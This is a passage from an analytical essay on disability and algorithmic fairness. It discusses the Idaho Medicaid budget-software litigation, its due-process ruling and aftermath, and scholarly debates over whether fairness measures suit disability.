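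The department had planned to base these amounts on 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010, but it used only 733 of them, or 21%. About 1,300 were plainly wrong, hundreds had identity numbers that matched nobody, and one showed a budget of $24 million. The department's staff estimated that the software gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, which would be 360 to 540 people. Before the state abolished human reviews, participants could request one, and reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. People who ask for a review are more likely to have a bad budget, so the figure does not apply to everyone, but it is too high for a sound system.

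None of the group measures could have detected this, because everyone in the programme was disabled. The counterfactual test doesn't help either, because a participant without a disability would rightly be ineligible, so the decision always changes. The useful comparisons were between a person's budget and their needs, and between the software's figure and a reviewer's.

The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget allowed. The court replied that "averages do not negate specifics", since hundreds of people could still have too little. It held that the software was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. The complaint had also alleged unequal treatment, but this ruling did not rest on discrimination. Trewin and colleagues go further than the court did when they cite the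 case as an example of "biased AI". The software was closer to a spreadsheet than to a modern machine learning model, and the court objected to its errors and the lack of any proper way to correct them.

Programmes can also lack an outside comparison group for other characteristics, such as gender and age. Software that allocated maternity care would have no men to compare with women, and software for state pensions would have few young people to compare with older people. But disabled people depend on many such programmes, so the problem probably arises more often for them.

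The case has still not produced a working replacement. The department agreed in a settlement to build a new system but missed a court deadline of June 2022. In March 2025 the US District Court for the District of Idaho held the department in contempt (*Memorandum Decision & Order*, 2025). The department has had to go "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (January 2026).

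### Justice and measurement

Bennett and Keyes base their case against fairness as the frame for disability on four objections from the ethicist Anna Lauren Hoffmann. Fairness analysis focuses on raising the position of disadvantaged people without addressing what the powerful should give up. It requires clearly defined traits. It tends to deal with one identity at a time, although many people face several kinds of discrimination at once. It also concentrates on particular goods, such as jobs, when the same standards of normality disadvantage people throughout their lives.

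Software that describes the world to blind people, for example, recognises household objects less well in poorer and non-Western homes. A fairness researcher would train it on more varied pictures. Bennett and Keyes accept that this would reduce errors, but think it would leave other problems untouched. A blind person would rely less on their own judgement and more on an expensive commercial product whose workings they cannot inspect. The same technology could help the police watch people. And developers would still treat sight as the best way to know the world, instead of improving tools for touch or hearing.

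In a related criticism, Tang and colleagues (2026) reject a fixed division between disabled and non-disabled people and ask who decides what counts as a correct result. For example, developers of sign language software often judge it against hearing interpreters rather than the way deaf people sign.

Most of these objections apply equally to race and gender. Only the need for clearly defined traits is a much bigger problem for disability. Bennett and Keyes therefore have a good case that fairness measures are incomplete, but a weaker case that they shouldn't be used for disability in particular.

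In the main reply, Simson and colleagues agree that fairness research tends to oversimplify disability, but call recognizing its complexity a "double-edged sword". Researchers who think a subject is too complicated to measure may avoid it, and nobody then notices the harm. Even in speech recognition, where the question is fairly narrow, work on errors with disabled speakers received little attention at fairness conferences.

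Justice and measurement supported each other in Idaho. The court's orders were mostly about power. The department had to explain its decisions, write down its standards, let participants use their assessment forms as evidence, and make sure each had a competent helper before it confirmed a cut. But the court justified these orders with numbers, including the 733 usable records, the 10% to 15% of budgets that were inadequate, and the 62% of reviews that ended in an increase. The department had never counted how many people received too little. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the participants had to sue to get an explanation of the formula, which the department had called a trade secret.
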